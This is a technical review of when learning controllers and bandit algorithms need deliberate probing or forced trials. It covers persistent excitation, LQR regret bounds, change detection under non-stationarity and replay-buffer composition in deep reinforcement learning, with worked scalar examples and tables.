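Learning methods for continuous-time control usually add the probing signal at the plant's input. Wallace and Si (2023) point out in *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning* that a good controller suppresses disturbances that enter there, so it also suppresses the probing signal needed for learning. In the first-order example with correct estimates, the feedback cancels four fifths of any slow probing signal added to the input.

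Wallace and Si vary the set-point as well, so that the controller works to reproduce the variation in the output instead of removing it. In simulations of a hypersonic vehicle, which is unstable without control, they found that this made the learning calculation less sensitive to small errors in the data. The operator must accept visible movement in the output. The warning from Jenkins and colleagues also applies, since a rich set-point does not determine the strength of the excitation inside the loop.

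### Reusing stored data

A controller's signals usually vary at start-up or after a large change in load. Concurrent learning stores selected data from these periods and uses it alongside current data in every later update.

Two records are enough for the first-order plant. Suppose it starts with y = 0 and a set-point of 1. The controller applies u = 5, and the output begins to rise at a rate of 5, which shows that b is 1. The later steady state shows that b/c is 1, so c is also 1. If the estimates then drift to −0.1, the model predicts a rate of −0.5 for the stored start-up record instead of 5. This error pulls the estimates back long before a burst could begin.

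Kamalapurkar, Reish and colleagues (2017) state the general condition in *Concurrent Learning for Parameter Estimation Using Dynamic State-Derivative Estimators*. The sum of φφᵀ over the stored records must have full rank, meaning the records together cover every direction. Excitation then has to last only long enough to fill the store. Engineers call this finite excitation and can check it from the stored data while the plant runs.

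The method also needs the plant's rate of change at the time of each record. Sensors often do not measure this rate, and early estimates of it can be poor. Kamalapurkar and colleagues therefore collect newer records in a second store. They replace the old store with the new one only when the new one covers every direction well enough and a minimum time has passed. They prove that, with this procedure, the estimation errors shrink to within a bound that the designer can make small.

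The same rule is a weakness if the plant changes during steady operation. The new records all point in much the same direction, so the rule never lets them replace the old ones, and the estimator keeps returning to an outdated model of the plant. Concurrent learning protects against forgetting and drift, but it still needs fresh variation in the signals to track changes such as wear.

Extending the method to deep neural networks is difficult because the output depends nonlinearly on the weights in the inner layers. The regressor becomes the network's Jacobian, a matrix of how sensitive the output is to each weight, which changes as the weights change. Makumi and colleagues update all the layers during operation, but their convergence proof still requires the Jacobian to be persistently exciting. In simulation, their method approximated the plant with about 50 per cent less error than an earlier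 method that updated only the output layer continuously.

Hart, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation*, replaced this requirement with finite excitation for all layers. They simulated two nonlinear plants following two repeating paths for 100 seconds. Their two update rules reduced the error in the learned model by 40.5 to 73.6 per cent along the path, and by 59 to 75 per cent at random test points away from it, compared with a network that did not use stored data.

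Tracking hardly changed. For one plant on the circular path, the model error fell from 1.56 to 0.41, while the tracking error fell only from 0.0146 to 0.0144 radians. A controller can evidently follow its target very well with a poor model, so good tracking is weak evidence that it has learned an accurate one.

These simulations do not test a long quiet period, because the plants moved constantly. The store held only the latest two seconds of data, so if the plants had stood still for longer than that, it would have contained only steady data. Hart and colleagues also added an artificial disturbance to the weight updates to encourage exploration. On one of the two paths, one update rule never met the finite excitation condition but still improved the model, so the proof does not account for all of the benefit. The work advances the theory, but a different experiment would be needed to show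 that deep networks retain learned information through months of steady operation.

### Variation that the environment supplies

Sometimes the environment varies enough for a learner to learn without ever exploring. In a contextual bandit problem, a learner receives a description of each new case, chooses one of several options, and observes only that option's reward. A doctor choosing between two treatments for a series of patients faces this problem and may have ethical reasons not to experiment.

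Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved that a greedy learner can do as well as exploring ones, up to a constant factor, if the cases vary enough. Their condition, covariate diversity, requires a positive constant λ₀ such that, for every vector w,

the smallest eigenvalue of E[XXᵀ · 1{Xᵀw ≥ 0}] is at least λ₀

Here X describes a case, and the indicator 1{…} keeps only the cases on one side of a plane. The condition closely resembles the lower limit in persistent excitation, but it averages over cases instead of integrating over time. It uses only one side because a greedy choice between two options divides the cases along such a plane, and each option must still receive cases that vary in every direction, whatever the current estimates are.

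If there are two options and covariate diversity holds, then under some standard assumptions the greedy learner's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases, which is the best possible rate. Without covariate diversity, the learner may still succeed, but it can also settle on wrong choices, and its regret then grows in proportion to the number of cases.

The condition fails if every description includes the same constant, as in models with a baseline effect for each treatment. An unlucky early estimate of the baseline could make one treatment look worse for every patient, and the doctor would never try it again.

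Bastani and colleagues also propose Greedy-First, a method for learners that cannot check the condition in advance. It starts greedily and switches to an algorithm that explores if its estimates are not improving at the expected rate. They cite a later comparison by Bietti and colleagues, in which the greedy learner had lower regret than a wide range of other algorithms on more than 400 of 524 datasets. At least in datasets of that kind, the signals often seem to vary enough without deliberate exploration.

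Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, found that when the set of possible reward patterns is known and finite, greedy learning succeeds in the long run if and only if the problem has a property they call partial identifiability. Almost any reasonable algorithm also succeeds on problems with this property. A greedy algorithm's success is therefore due mostly to the problem, and may not carry over if conditions become more uniform.

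A steady environment lacks this variation. If every patient were identical, XXᵀ would have information in only one direction. The seller who got stuck at the uninformative price had no varying contexts either, and Bastani and colleagues note that changes in demand can move a greedy seller off such a price.

In a control loop, unlike in the bandit, good control can also cancel the variation that the environment supplies. If a heating controller compensates perfectly for the weather, the valve opens wider in each colder hour and the room temperature stays the same. The records then show how much valve opening offsets one degree of cold, but not how much either would change the room temperature by itself. Separating the two effects requires the valve to move at some point for a reason other than the weather, such as a lower set-point at night.

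## When does an optimal controller still need to probe?

When a controller computes its input from the plant's state alone, the input always moves in step with the state, so nobody can use the operating records to separate their effects. The heating valve that follows the weather has the same problem. This happens even if the controller has the best possible settings for its plant, and more data of the same kind do not help. Whether the controller needs to probe depends on whether the missing knowledge would change its actions.

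### What a fixed feedback hides

Control theorists mostly study this question with the linear-quadratic regulator. The plant is linear,

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t+1)

where x is the state, u the input and w random noise. The cost at each step is a quadratic function of the state and the input. If the controller knows the matrices A and B, its best long-run policy is a fixed feedback u = −Kx, with a gain K that depends on A and B. Under this feedback the plant follows

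x(t+1) = (A − BK) x(t) + w(t+1)

The noise keeps the state moving, so given enough time the controller can learn A − BK to any accuracy. But A and B affect the data only through this combination. If both change in a way that leaves A − BK the same, the loop behaves exactly as before.

A plant with one state and one input shows the consequences. Suppose the cost is x² + u² per step and the noise has variance 1. For coefficients a and b, the best gain is

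K = abp / (1 + b²p), where p = 1 + a²p / (1 + b²p)

and p is also the lowest possible average cost per step. With a = b = 1, the second equation reduces to p² = p + 1, so p is 1.618 and K is 0.618. The closed loop multiplies the state by 1 − 0.618 = 0.382 at each step. Now suppose that a is really 1.0618 and b is 1.1. The same feedback gives 1.0618 − 1.1 × 0.618, which is again 0.382, but the best gain for this plant is about 0.639.

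The table lists several plants that all have a closed loop of 0.382 when K is 0.618.

| a | b | Best gain | Average cost with K = 0.618 | Average cost with the best gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.382 | 0 | 0 | 1.618 | 1.171 |
| 0.691 | 0.5 | 0.382 | 1.618 | 1.528 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.618 | 1.618 | 1.618 |
| 1.062 | 1.1 | 0.639 | 1.618 | 1.617 |
| 1.618 | 2 | 0.698 | 1.618 | 1.564 |

The states, inputs and costs have the same distribution for all five plants, so not even the running cost gives a hint. When b is 0, the actuator does nothing, and the controller pays 38 per cent more than necessary for useless inputs. (An actuator that failed while a stayed at 1 would be easy to notice, because the closed loop would jump from 0.382 to 1. A change is invisible only if a and b move together.)

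The integrator with unknown gain does not have this problem because a is known to be 1. The controller can then calculate b from the closed-loop coefficient 1 − bK, as long as K is not zero.

### The price of probing

The obvious remedy is to add a random probing signal η with variance σ², so that u = −Kx + η. The plants in the table have a = 1 + 0.618δ and b = 1 + δ. The next state therefore differs from the prediction for a = b = 1 by δ(0.618x + u). This equals δη, which means only the probing signal carries information about δ. Each step adds σ² to the precision of the estimate of δ, so after T steps the squared error is about 1/(σ²T).

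Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, worked out what such an error costs. They proved that if the model error is small enough, the extra cost per step of a certainty-equivalent controller is at most proportional to the square of that error. Over T steps this comes to about T × 1/(σ²T), or 1/σ². The probing itself costs an amount proportional to Tσ². Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is therefore

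1/σ² + Tσ²

which is smallest when σ² is of order 1/√T. Both terms are then of order √T. A controller that does not know T in advance can let σ² shrink as 1/√t. An earlier analysis by Dean and colleagues used a more defensive controller, whose guaranteed loss was proportional to the error instead of its square, and arrived at T^(2/3). Mania and colleagues credit Faradonbeh and colleagues with first noticing that certainty equivalence with added noise achieves √T.

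The constants are small in the scalar example. Probing adds about 2.6σ² to the cost per step, and an error of δ adds about 0.17δ². A rough calculation that ignores the start-up period gives a best schedule of σ² = 0.18/√t and a regret of about 1.9√T. Over 10,000 steps, the regret is about 190, or 1.2 per cent of the total cost. By the end, the probing signal has a standard deviation of 0.04, compared with 0.67 for the rest of the input.

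Even probing that adds this little loss may not be worthwhile. If b is really 1.1, a controller that keeps its gain at 0.618 loses only 0.0015 per step, so probing would need more than a million steps to make up for the loss it adds. If the actuator does nothing, the controller loses 0.45 per step, and probing makes up for its added loss quickly.

Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, showed that when A and B are both unknown, for any algorithm and almost any plant, there is a nearby plant on which the algorithm's regret is at least of order √T. This ruled out regret that grows only with the logarithm of T, which some researchers had hoped for because the cost curves upwards around the best gain, and this is enough for logarithmic regret in many simpler learning problems. To do well on all the nearby plants, the controller has to find out which one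 it has. But the plants look the same under inputs close to the best ones for the original plant, so the controller has to deviate from those inputs, which adds to its regret.

Simchowitz and Foster also found that for a plant with n states and m inputs, which has nm independent invisible changes, the best achievable regret is of order √(m²nT), up to logarithmic factors. Certainty equivalence with random noise reaches this rate, so more sophisticated exploration cannot make regret grow more slowly for this class of plants. Optimistic algorithms, which act as if the plant were as favourable as the data allow, also achieve regret of order √T.

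These guarantees apply once the estimates are fairly good. Mania and colleagues point out that a certainty-equivalent controller needs a much more accurate model than a robust one before it is guaranteed to stabilise the plant. While uncertainty is moderate, the robust controller can be the better choice.

### Low regret leaves poor estimates

A controller that probes as little as possible also learns little. In the scalar example, the estimate of b still has a standard error of about 0.17 after 10,000 steps on the best schedule. The controller performs well because an error of that size has little effect while the plant and the objective stay the same.

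*Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2021) proves that this trade-off is general. It considers a learner that experiments for T steps, within a limit on average input energy, and then proposes a fixed controller. Only the final controller's performance counts. With the best experiment, that controller's excess cost per step is of order 1/T. If the learner instead keeps its regret to the optimal √T, the excess cost is at least of order 1/√T, which after a million steps is a thousand times larger, ignoring constants.

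The trade-off in the scalar example is a good argument for separate commissioning tests. Probing with a constant variance of 0.1 for 10,000 steps raises the running cost by 16 per cent but reduces the standard error of b to about 0.03.

Extra probing can go into quantities that matter little for control. Wagenmaker and colleagues give an example in which one part of the state responds slowly and builds up large deviations. A general-purpose identification experiment puts most of its energy into the other parts, which are harder to excite. An experiment designed for the control task concentrates on the slow part, because most of the control cost comes from there. The advantage of the task-specific experiment grows without limit as the slow part approaches instability.

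### When the hidden change does no harm

Probing for a parameter change that the controller's data don't reveal is pointless if the change doesn't affect the best gain. In *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems*, Ziemann and Sandberg (2022) build their theory on the distinction between hidden changes that affect the best gain and those that don't, which they introduced in two 2021 papers. They call a problem uninformative if data from the optimal policy contain no information about some parameter change that would alter the best gain.

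Their proof shows that the information any policy collects is, roughly, at most what the optimal policy would collect plus a multiple of the regret. The optimal policy collects no information about an invisible change, so a controller with regret of order √T can collect information of order √T at most, whereas ordinary sampling would give it an amount proportional to T. They trace the underlying observation, that optimal feedback typically makes a poor experiment, to work in the 1980s by Polderman and by Lin and colleagues.

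The exception is when the only aim is to minimise the variance of the output. Gevers and Ljung found in 1986 that the optimal controller is then itself the best experiment, as Ziemann and Sandberg recount. In the scalar plant, for example, the best gain with no penalty on inputs is a/b, which makes the closed-loop coefficient zero. Any other plant whose closed-loop coefficient is zero under this feedback has the same ratio a/b, and therefore the same best gain. The invisible change is harmful because of the penalty on inputs.

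Ziemann and Sandberg had shown that uninformative problems have regret of at least order √T. They had also asked whether logarithmic regret is possible whenever this obstruction is absent. Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, answered yes in September, for plants close to a known nominal model. In this setting A and B depend linearly, apart from a constant, on a set of unknown parameters. Let v be a direction in which the parameters might change, and A[v] and B[v] the resulting changes in the two matrices. The change is invisible under the nominal optimal feedback if

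A[v] − B[v]K = 0

Controller identifiability holds if every invisible change leaves the optimal gain unchanged to first order, meaning that the derivative of K in the direction v is zero. Liu proves that this first-order condition is enough for every sufficiently small invisible change from the nominal model to leave the optimal gain exactly the same.

The theorem gives three growth rates for the lowest possible worst-case regret:

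- If the optimal gain does not change to first order in any direction, the regret stays bounded.
- If it changes in some direction and controller identifiability holds, the regret is of order log T.
- If controller identifiability fails, the regret is of order √T.

The scalar plant can show all three, depending on what the controller already knows.

| What is unknown | Invisible change | Effect on the best gain | Regret |
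| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b, with a known to be 0 | Any change in b | None, since the best input is always zero | Bounded |
| b, with a known to be 1 | None | Not applicable | log T |
| a and b, both near 1 | a and b moving together | Changes it | √T |

"Worst case" here covers only plants within a distance proportional to T^(−1/4) of the nominal model, which is about 0.1 for 10,000 steps and 0.03 for a million, up to a constant factor. For these plants, a controller that keeps its nominal gain already has regret of order √T, so when controller identifiability fails, probing can improve on doing nothing by at most a constant factor. Probing becomes necessary when the uncertainty stays fixed as T grows, because a fixed wrong gain then adds regret at every step. Liu also proves that logarithmic regret is possible for a small neighbourhood of fixed size if controller identifiability holds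 and A is invertible.

The algorithm that achieves log T does not probe. It is a certainty-equivalent controller that updates its gain at doubling intervals and estimates only the visible part of the parameters, for which the plant's ordinary noise provides enough variation. In simulations of up to 16,384 steps, the error in the full set of parameters levelled off at about the size of the invisible part, while the error in the controller kept falling. A controller can therefore approach the best gain without ever learning the invisible part.

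In one of Liu's examples, the optimal feedback is u = −0.3x₁, where x₁ is the first of two state variables. The invisible change adds a multiple of 0.3x₁ + u to the second variable, which does not depend directly on its own past values. The existing feedback keeps this extra term at zero, so the controller does not need to act differently.

Such harmless cases are probably uncommon. Liu shows that if A is invertible, controller identifiability holds only when the optimal closed loop reveals every change in the plant. A harmless invisible change can therefore occur only if A is not invertible, meaning some combination of the state variables has no effect on the next state. Sampling a continuous linear process at regular intervals produces an invertible A unless the model includes a delay.

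### When part of the state is hidden

Most real controllers measure only part of the state, through noisy sensors. *Expected Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets* (Liu, November 2026) classifies these problems too. Here the set of possible plants is fixed instead of shrinking as T grows, and the noise levels may also be unknown.

The classification compares pairs of possible plants using three squared differences: g between their optimal control laws, d between their behavior under the same optimal controller, and m between their output responses to inputs. A controller that accepts a loss of about g per step can deviate from the optimal law by a squared amount of about g. These deviations provide information about the difference in response at a rate of gm. Over T steps, the controller collects a total of about T(d + gm) information.

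Let ρ be the smallest exponent, at least 1, for which d + gm is always at least a constant times g^ρ. (The full definition first divides the set into parts in which any plant's optimal controller stabilises all the others.) The hardest pairs to tell apart have Tg^ρ close to 1, so g is about T^(−1/ρ) and the loss over T steps is about T^(1−1/ρ). When ρ is 1, this argument gives only a constant, but the true rate is log T. In the scalar example with both coefficients unknown, d is zero and g and m are both proportional to δ². That makes d + gm proportional to g², so ρ is 2 and the regret is √T.

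Regret can also grow at rates between log T and √T. In one of Liu's examples, the optimal law depends on two unknown coefficients through ab/(1 + b²). Near b = 1, this expression hardly changes with b, so an error in b does little harm, and regret grows as T^(1/3). If the model and cost coefficients are given exactly, for instance as decimals, a finite procedure can compute the growth rate before the controller collects any data.

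At the other extreme, regret can be linear. Consider a plant with a measured variable z and a hidden variable h:

z(t+1) = w₁(t+1)
h(t+1) = θ z(t) + u(t) + w₂(t+1)

The controller measures only y = z + v, where v is sensor noise. All the noise variances are 1, and the cost is z² + h² + u². The best input is −θy/4, which partly cancels the effect of z on h. But θ and the input affect only h, which no sensor measures. The measurements don't depend on either, so no probing signal can reveal θ.

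If θ may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the best worst-case policy is to do nothing. Its loss per step is up to 0.25 higher, or about 9 per cent, than that of a controller that knows θ, and this gap lasts as long as the plant runs. A controller could be in this position if it is judged on the temperature of a room that has no thermometer, and it would need another sensor.

Liu proves that regret grows no faster than √T if the cost depends only on the measured outputs and the inputs, with fixed positive weights on both. The bound holds because a parameter that never affects the measurements cannot affect this cost either.

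### What the theorems assume

All these results concern linear plants, whose response is proportional to the size of the input, so very small probing signals are enough. On a real heating valve, gentle probing around the usual position would not show whether the valve still opens all the way.

The parameters also stay fixed, so the probing signal can fade as 1/√t and still provide enough data to estimate them. If the plant keeps changing, a fading signal eventually becomes too weak to track the changes.

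Finally, the theorems concern expected cost and impose no hard safety limits, so a rare, violent movement is acceptable if the average stays low. For example, the policy in Liu's November paper finds a stabilising controller by sending in a series of pulses, each larger than the last and all larger than any input or output so far. If a later output or planned input exceeds a threshold, the policy starts again with larger pulses. These pulses add at most a logarithmic amount to the expected regret, but few operators would allow them on a boiler. Hard limits can also change how fast regret grows, as they do for Saligrama's heating device.

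The rates are a poor guide to how long learning takes on a particular plant, because the constants can be very large. Ziemann and Sandberg report that for many reasonable classes of plants, quantities omitted from the √T notation can affect the regret exponentially. Plants that are hard to control or observe are also hard to learn to control.

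## What does passivity cost when conditions change?

Exploration that fades over time suits a plant that never changes. If conditions can change, a learner that has nearly stopped exploring may take a very long time to detect a change.

Researchers have measured this cost most precisely in bandit problems, where a learner sees only the reward of the action it chose.

### The price of neglecting an action

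If the rewards never change, good bandit algorithms have regret that grows with log T, because they try the worse actions only about log T times in T steps. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) proves that exploring this rarely can lead to much higher regret when rewards change abruptly. Any policy with logarithmic regret under constant rewards has regret of at least order T / log T in some problem with changing rewards.

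An example with two actions shows why. Suppose action A succeeds 50 per cent of the time and action B 40 per cent. The policy settles on A and tries B about log T times in T steps. These trials divide the run into about log T stretches, so at least one stretch of about T / log T steps contains no trial of B. If B's success rate rises to 90 per cent during that stretch and then returns to 40 per cent, the policy's observations are the same as if nothing had changed. It therefore keeps choosing A for the whole stretch and averages 0.4 fewer successes per step than it would have with B.

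The full proof also has to deal with trials at random times, and with the fact that one lucky payoff is weak evidence of a change. Garivier and Moulines divide the run into equal blocks that contain only a few trials of B on average, and improve B in one block chosen at random. The policy usually makes too few trials in that block to notice. This gives a general trade-off:

regret with the change ≥ C × T / (regret without the change)

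where C depends on the rewards but not on T. For a million steps, leaving out C, the trade-off looks like this:

| Regret if nothing changes | Lowest possible regret if B changes at a bad time |
| --- | --- |
| log T, about 14 | T / log T, about 72,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 |
| √T, or 1,000 | 1,000 |

No policy can keep both columns below order √T. A learner that prepares for change therefore accepts more loss in quiet periods, here 1,000 instead of 14, to avoid a far larger loss later.

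These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. With the payoffs above, C is about 0.06, and even the most efficient policies try B about 690 times in a million steps. Most of these trials come early, and only about 34 fall in the second half of the run, or one every 15,000 steps. The learner therefore takes longer to detect a change after a longer quiet period.

A learner can also be slow to respond to a change that it observes at every step. In a simulation by Garivier and Moulines, one of three actions gave a reward 40 per cent of the time, except between steps 3,000 and 5,000, when it did so 90 per cent of the time. The best alternative stayed at 50 per cent. The standard algorithm, UCB, chooses the action with the highest plausible reward. It detected the improvement quickly but took a very long time to abandon the action after it got worse. UCB averages all past rewards, so each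 step at the 90 per cent rate takes four steps at the 40 per cent rate to bring the average down to 50 per cent. Versions that discounted or discarded old rewards recovered much sooner.

### Forced trials and change detectors

One remedy is to make the learner try every action on a schedule and watch the rewards for signs of change. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2025) combines three parts that a designer can choose separately. An ordinary bandit algorithm makes most of the choices. At regular intervals, the procedure interrupts it and tries each action once. A change detector records each action's rewards and checks whether separate averages before and after some moment fit them much better than a single average. When the detector raises an alarm, the procedure discards all its data and starts again.

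The schedule balances two costs. If the learner spends a fraction α of its time on forced trials, they cost at most about αT. The detector needs about log T rewards from an action to recognise a change in it. With A actions, collecting them takes about (A/α) log T steps, and the learner pays for this delay at each of N changes. The two costs are equal when

α = √(A N log T / T)

The learner does not know N, so Huang and colleagues use the number of alarms so far plus one instead. With two actions and a million steps, the initial α is about 0.5 per cent, ignoring a constant factor, or one forced trial of each action every 380 steps.

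With this schedule, regret is at most of order √(A N T log T). Huang and colleagues prove that no method can do better than √(A N T) in the worst case, so the schedule is nearly optimal. The guarantee holds only if changes are large enough to detect and at least about √(T log T) steps apart, or roughly 3,700 steps in a run of a million.

In simulations by Huang and colleagues, with five actions, 100,000 steps and about ten changes per run, the bandit algorithm klUCB had an average regret of 8,541 on its own and 972 with a detector and forced trials. Without detection, klUCB also did worse than plain UCB, whose regret was 7,563, although klUCB is better when nothing changes. They attribute this to UCB trying inferior actions more often, as the trade-off above would suggest.

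These results are good evidence for change detection but weak evidence for forced trials. The average delay before an alarm was only about 25 steps, while the schedule forced a trial of each action less than once per thousand steps in the runs with about ten changes. Almost all the alarms must therefore have come from actions that the learner was already using. Huang and colleagues also switched forced trials off in runs of ten million steps. Over only 20 runs, average regret was 20,729 with forced trials (standard deviation 3,531) and 22,260 without them (standard deviation 6,533), so the difference could easily be chance. The case for forced trials rests mainly on the theory, which covers changes in actions that the learner has stopped using.

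*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the detectors used only forced trials. The learner had 100 possible actions, but their rewards all depended on the same ten unknown coefficients, so testing ten well-chosen actions was enough. In runs of a million steps, detecting a change took 7,482 steps on average when the learner tested these actions in a fixed order. The average fell to 3,288 steps when the learner concentrated on the actions whose rewards showed the most evidence of change, and regret fell by 13 per cent. Both delays are far longer than 25 steps, but the problems differ, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much slower detection becomes when it depends on occasional tests.

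The choice of detector matters too. An earlier method, MASTER, checks whether rewards violate a theoretical limit on regret instead of testing for a shift in the rewards themselves. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) found in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* that this test is ineffective in runs of up to at least 1.24 billion steps.

### Testing less often as the quiet period lengthens

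*Diminishing Exploration* (Li, Hsieh and Huang, 2024) uses a different schedule, in which the gap between rounds of forced trials grows with the square root of the time since the last alarm. In the simplest case, with two actions, the rounds start 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on steps after the alarm. After a million steps without an alarm, the learner has completed 1,000 rounds and the next is about 2,000 steps away.

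The regret is at most of order √(K M T log T), where K is the number of actions and M the number of periods between changes. The bound for Huang and colleagues' schedule has the same order, and again the learner doesn't need to know how many changes to expect. But each quiet period must be long enough relative to the one before it, and one of the two detectors that Li and colleagues analyse must also be given the size of the smallest change worth detecting. In a simulation with 20,000 steps and five periods, that detector with the new schedule had the lowest regret of the methods compared.

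Under this schedule, the longer a controller's environment has been steady, the longer the controller takes to detect a change. If a detector needs 50 new trials to recognise a change, the simple schedule takes about 12,500 steps to provide them after 10,000 quiet steps, and about 102,500 after a million. The regret bound holds because the delay is a smaller share of the longer run, but an operator who needs a neglected action in an emergency cares more about the delay itself.

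Real equipment also tends to wear gradually, while these methods assume abrupt changes. Gerogiannis and colleagues found in simulations that their method handled slow drift better than a method that discounts old data, but usually lost this advantage when drift was fast. They explain that slow drift looks like a constant environment over short periods and triggers a restart once enough change has accumulated. They have no proof for this case.

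Equipment can also change condition while idle. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (Li, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) extends the diminishing schedule to actions whose rewards shift between several states, even when the learner is not using those actions. The change detector then needs more data, because ordinary movement between states can look like a lasting change. In simulations of 100,000 steps with five periods, regret grew much faster without change detection.

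### When ordinary regulation reveals the change

Forced trials are unnecessary if a change affects what the controller already measures. In *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation*, Madhusudanarao and Singh (2026) study a controller that minimizes the variance of the output, with no penalty on inputs. The next output is a weighted sum of recent outputs and inputs plus a random disturbance. With the right settings, the controller cancels everything predictable and leaves only the disturbance, so the average squared output, called the output energy, equals the disturbance variance σ². If the plant changes enough to make the old settings wrong, the energy rises above this level.

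The integrator with unknown gain shows the size of this signal. Suppose the controller has learned that the gain is 1 and cancels each deviation completely, and the gain then falls to 0.5. Each correction now removes only half of the deviation, so the output follows y(t+1) = 0.5 y(t) + e(t+1). Its variance rises from σ² to σ² / (1 − 0.25), an increase of one third. (The formal guarantee does not cover the integrator, because it requires a plant that is stable without control.)

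The algorithm, PIECE-CD, repeats four steps:

1. Apply random inputs for a fixed period and estimate the plant's coefficients.
2. Regulate the output, refining the settings with each new measurement but keeping each input close to the one that the initial estimate would give. Clip any input that exceeds the actuator's limits.
3. Record the squared output at regular intervals and average the most recent values.
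4. If the average reaches σ² + Δ/2, discard the estimates and return to step 1.

Here Δ is the smallest increase in energy the designer expects a change to cause, so the threshold is halfway between the normal level and the lowest level expected after a change. For the integrator with half its gain and σ² = 1, Δ is 1/3 and the threshold is about 1.17.

Madhusudanarao and Singh prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm raises no false alarms, detects every change and has regret of order

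(C + 1) log((T + 1)/δ)

where C is the number of changes. Each change adds a cost of order log T for the delay, for the new round of random inputs and for refining the settings again. Monitoring adds no exploration cost because the controller uses outputs that it produces anyway. This is how the algorithm avoids the √T floor for bandits.

The conditions are demanding. The designer must know the disturbance variance, a bound on the size of the disturbances, the gap Δ and limits on how the plant can behave. Changes must be far enough apart for the controller to detect one and learn the new plant before the next occurs. The actuator must be strong enough to apply the ideal input. Madhusudanarao and Singh show that a controller whose actuator is persistently at its limit can have regret proportional to T even if it knows the plant exactly. An extended version also raises an alarm when the initial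 settings call for an input well beyond the actuator's limits, and can handle changes that make the old controller unstable.

The logarithm also comes with large constants. For a gap of 1/3, a disturbance variance of 1, outputs no larger than 2, a million steps and 95 per cent confidence, the theorem's formula requires a window of more than two million recorded outputs, which is longer than the run. A much shorter window would probably be enough in practice. For normally distributed noise, a rough calculation suggests that about 2,000 steps would separate the two energy levels in the integrator. Madhusudanarao and Singh report no experiments, so it is unclear how well the method works on a real plant.

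The method also works only if there is no penalty on inputs. With a penalty, no monitor of output energy could detect the invisible changes described in the previous section.

### Visible and hidden changes

Whether passivity delays detection depends on the kind of change. A visible change alters the plant's response to actions the controller already takes, so a passive controller can detect it by monitoring that response. A hidden change affects only the response to other actions, such as a neglected option in a bandit problem, a large command the controller never gives, or an input that varies independently of the state. The controller can find a hidden change only by acting differently.

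A weakened actuator can be an example of either. The numbers in the following illustration are invented. The plant is the integrator with a gain of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. A healthy actuator can apply any input between −20 and 20, and the output must not exceed 30.

If wear halves the effect of every command, the output variance rises by a third, as above, and a monitor can detect the fault during ordinary regulation. Suppose instead that small commands still work, but the actuator can no longer apply more than 10 in either direction. In quiet operation the controller's inputs have a standard deviation of 1, so it almost never commands more than 10. Its inputs, outputs and regret are the same as with a healthy actuator, however long the quiet period lasts.

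Then an emergency adds 15 to the output at every step for ten steps. Leaving out the noise, the output moves as follows:

| Step of the emergency | Output with a healthy actuator | Output with a weakened actuator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 30 |
| 5 | 15 | 35 |
| 10 | 15 | 60 |

The healthy actuator cancels each push one step later. The weakened one falls another 5 behind at every step, and the output passes its limit at step 5. The fault becomes visible at step 2, when the output reaches 20 instead of 15, but by then the controller has no stronger action available.

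One test command of 15 during the quiet period would have revealed the fault. It would move the output by 15 with a healthy actuator and by 10 with a weakened one, a difference of five noise standard deviations. Each test adds about 225 to the total squared error. Ordinary noise adds 1 per step, so testing every 10,000 steps would raise the total by about 2 per cent. During the emergency and the recovery, the undetected fault adds about 19,400, as much as 86 tests, not counting any damage from exceeding the limit.

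Whether the tests are worthwhile depends on how often actuators weaken and how often emergencies occur. The controller's records from quiet operation provide no evidence about either, which is one reason to schedule tests of emergency equipment instead of waiting for signs of wear. But the tests also add risk, because a command of 15 moves the output halfway to its limit, and an emergency that began at the same moment would move it the rest of the way.

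## Do deep reinforcement learning policies become passive in the same way?

A deep reinforcement learning policy can become as passive as a cautious adaptive controller, but usually for different reasons. Most of these policies don't estimate their own uncertainty, so uncertainty doesn't shrink their actions the way the variance P shrinks the cautious controller's input. They can become passive because their training data becomes too uniform, their actions become less random, their networks lose the ability to learn, or safety penalties train them to do very little, which is the cause most similar to turn-off.

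### How a neural policy learns from past experience

In a common setup for continuous control, two networks learn together. The policy network π receives the plant's state s and outputs an action a. The critic network Q estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1. After each step, the learner stores the state, the action, the reward r and the next state s′ in a replay buffer. It then draws a random batch of these records and adjusts the critic to bring Q(s, a) closer to

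r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

The learner also adjusts the policy towards actions the critic rates more highly. The buffer has a limited capacity, and new records usually overwrite the oldest. De Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2018) explain in *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control* that drawing records at random breaks up the correlation between successive measurements, which makes training more stable. The learner can also use each record many times.

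A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state, so the designer adds noise for exploration and often reduces it over time. Other algorithms learn how much noise to use. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is widely used in robotics, computes an average action, draws the actual action from a normal distribution around it, and adjusts the standard deviation σ during training. PPO learns only from recent runs of its current policy, so it has no long-term buffer.

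### When the buffer fills with routine

As control improves and exploration fades, the buffer fills with nearly identical records. De Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2015), in *The importance of experience replay database composition in deep reinforcement learning*, found that training can fail when the records cover too narrow a range of states and actions. Records of actions far from the best ones were particularly important.

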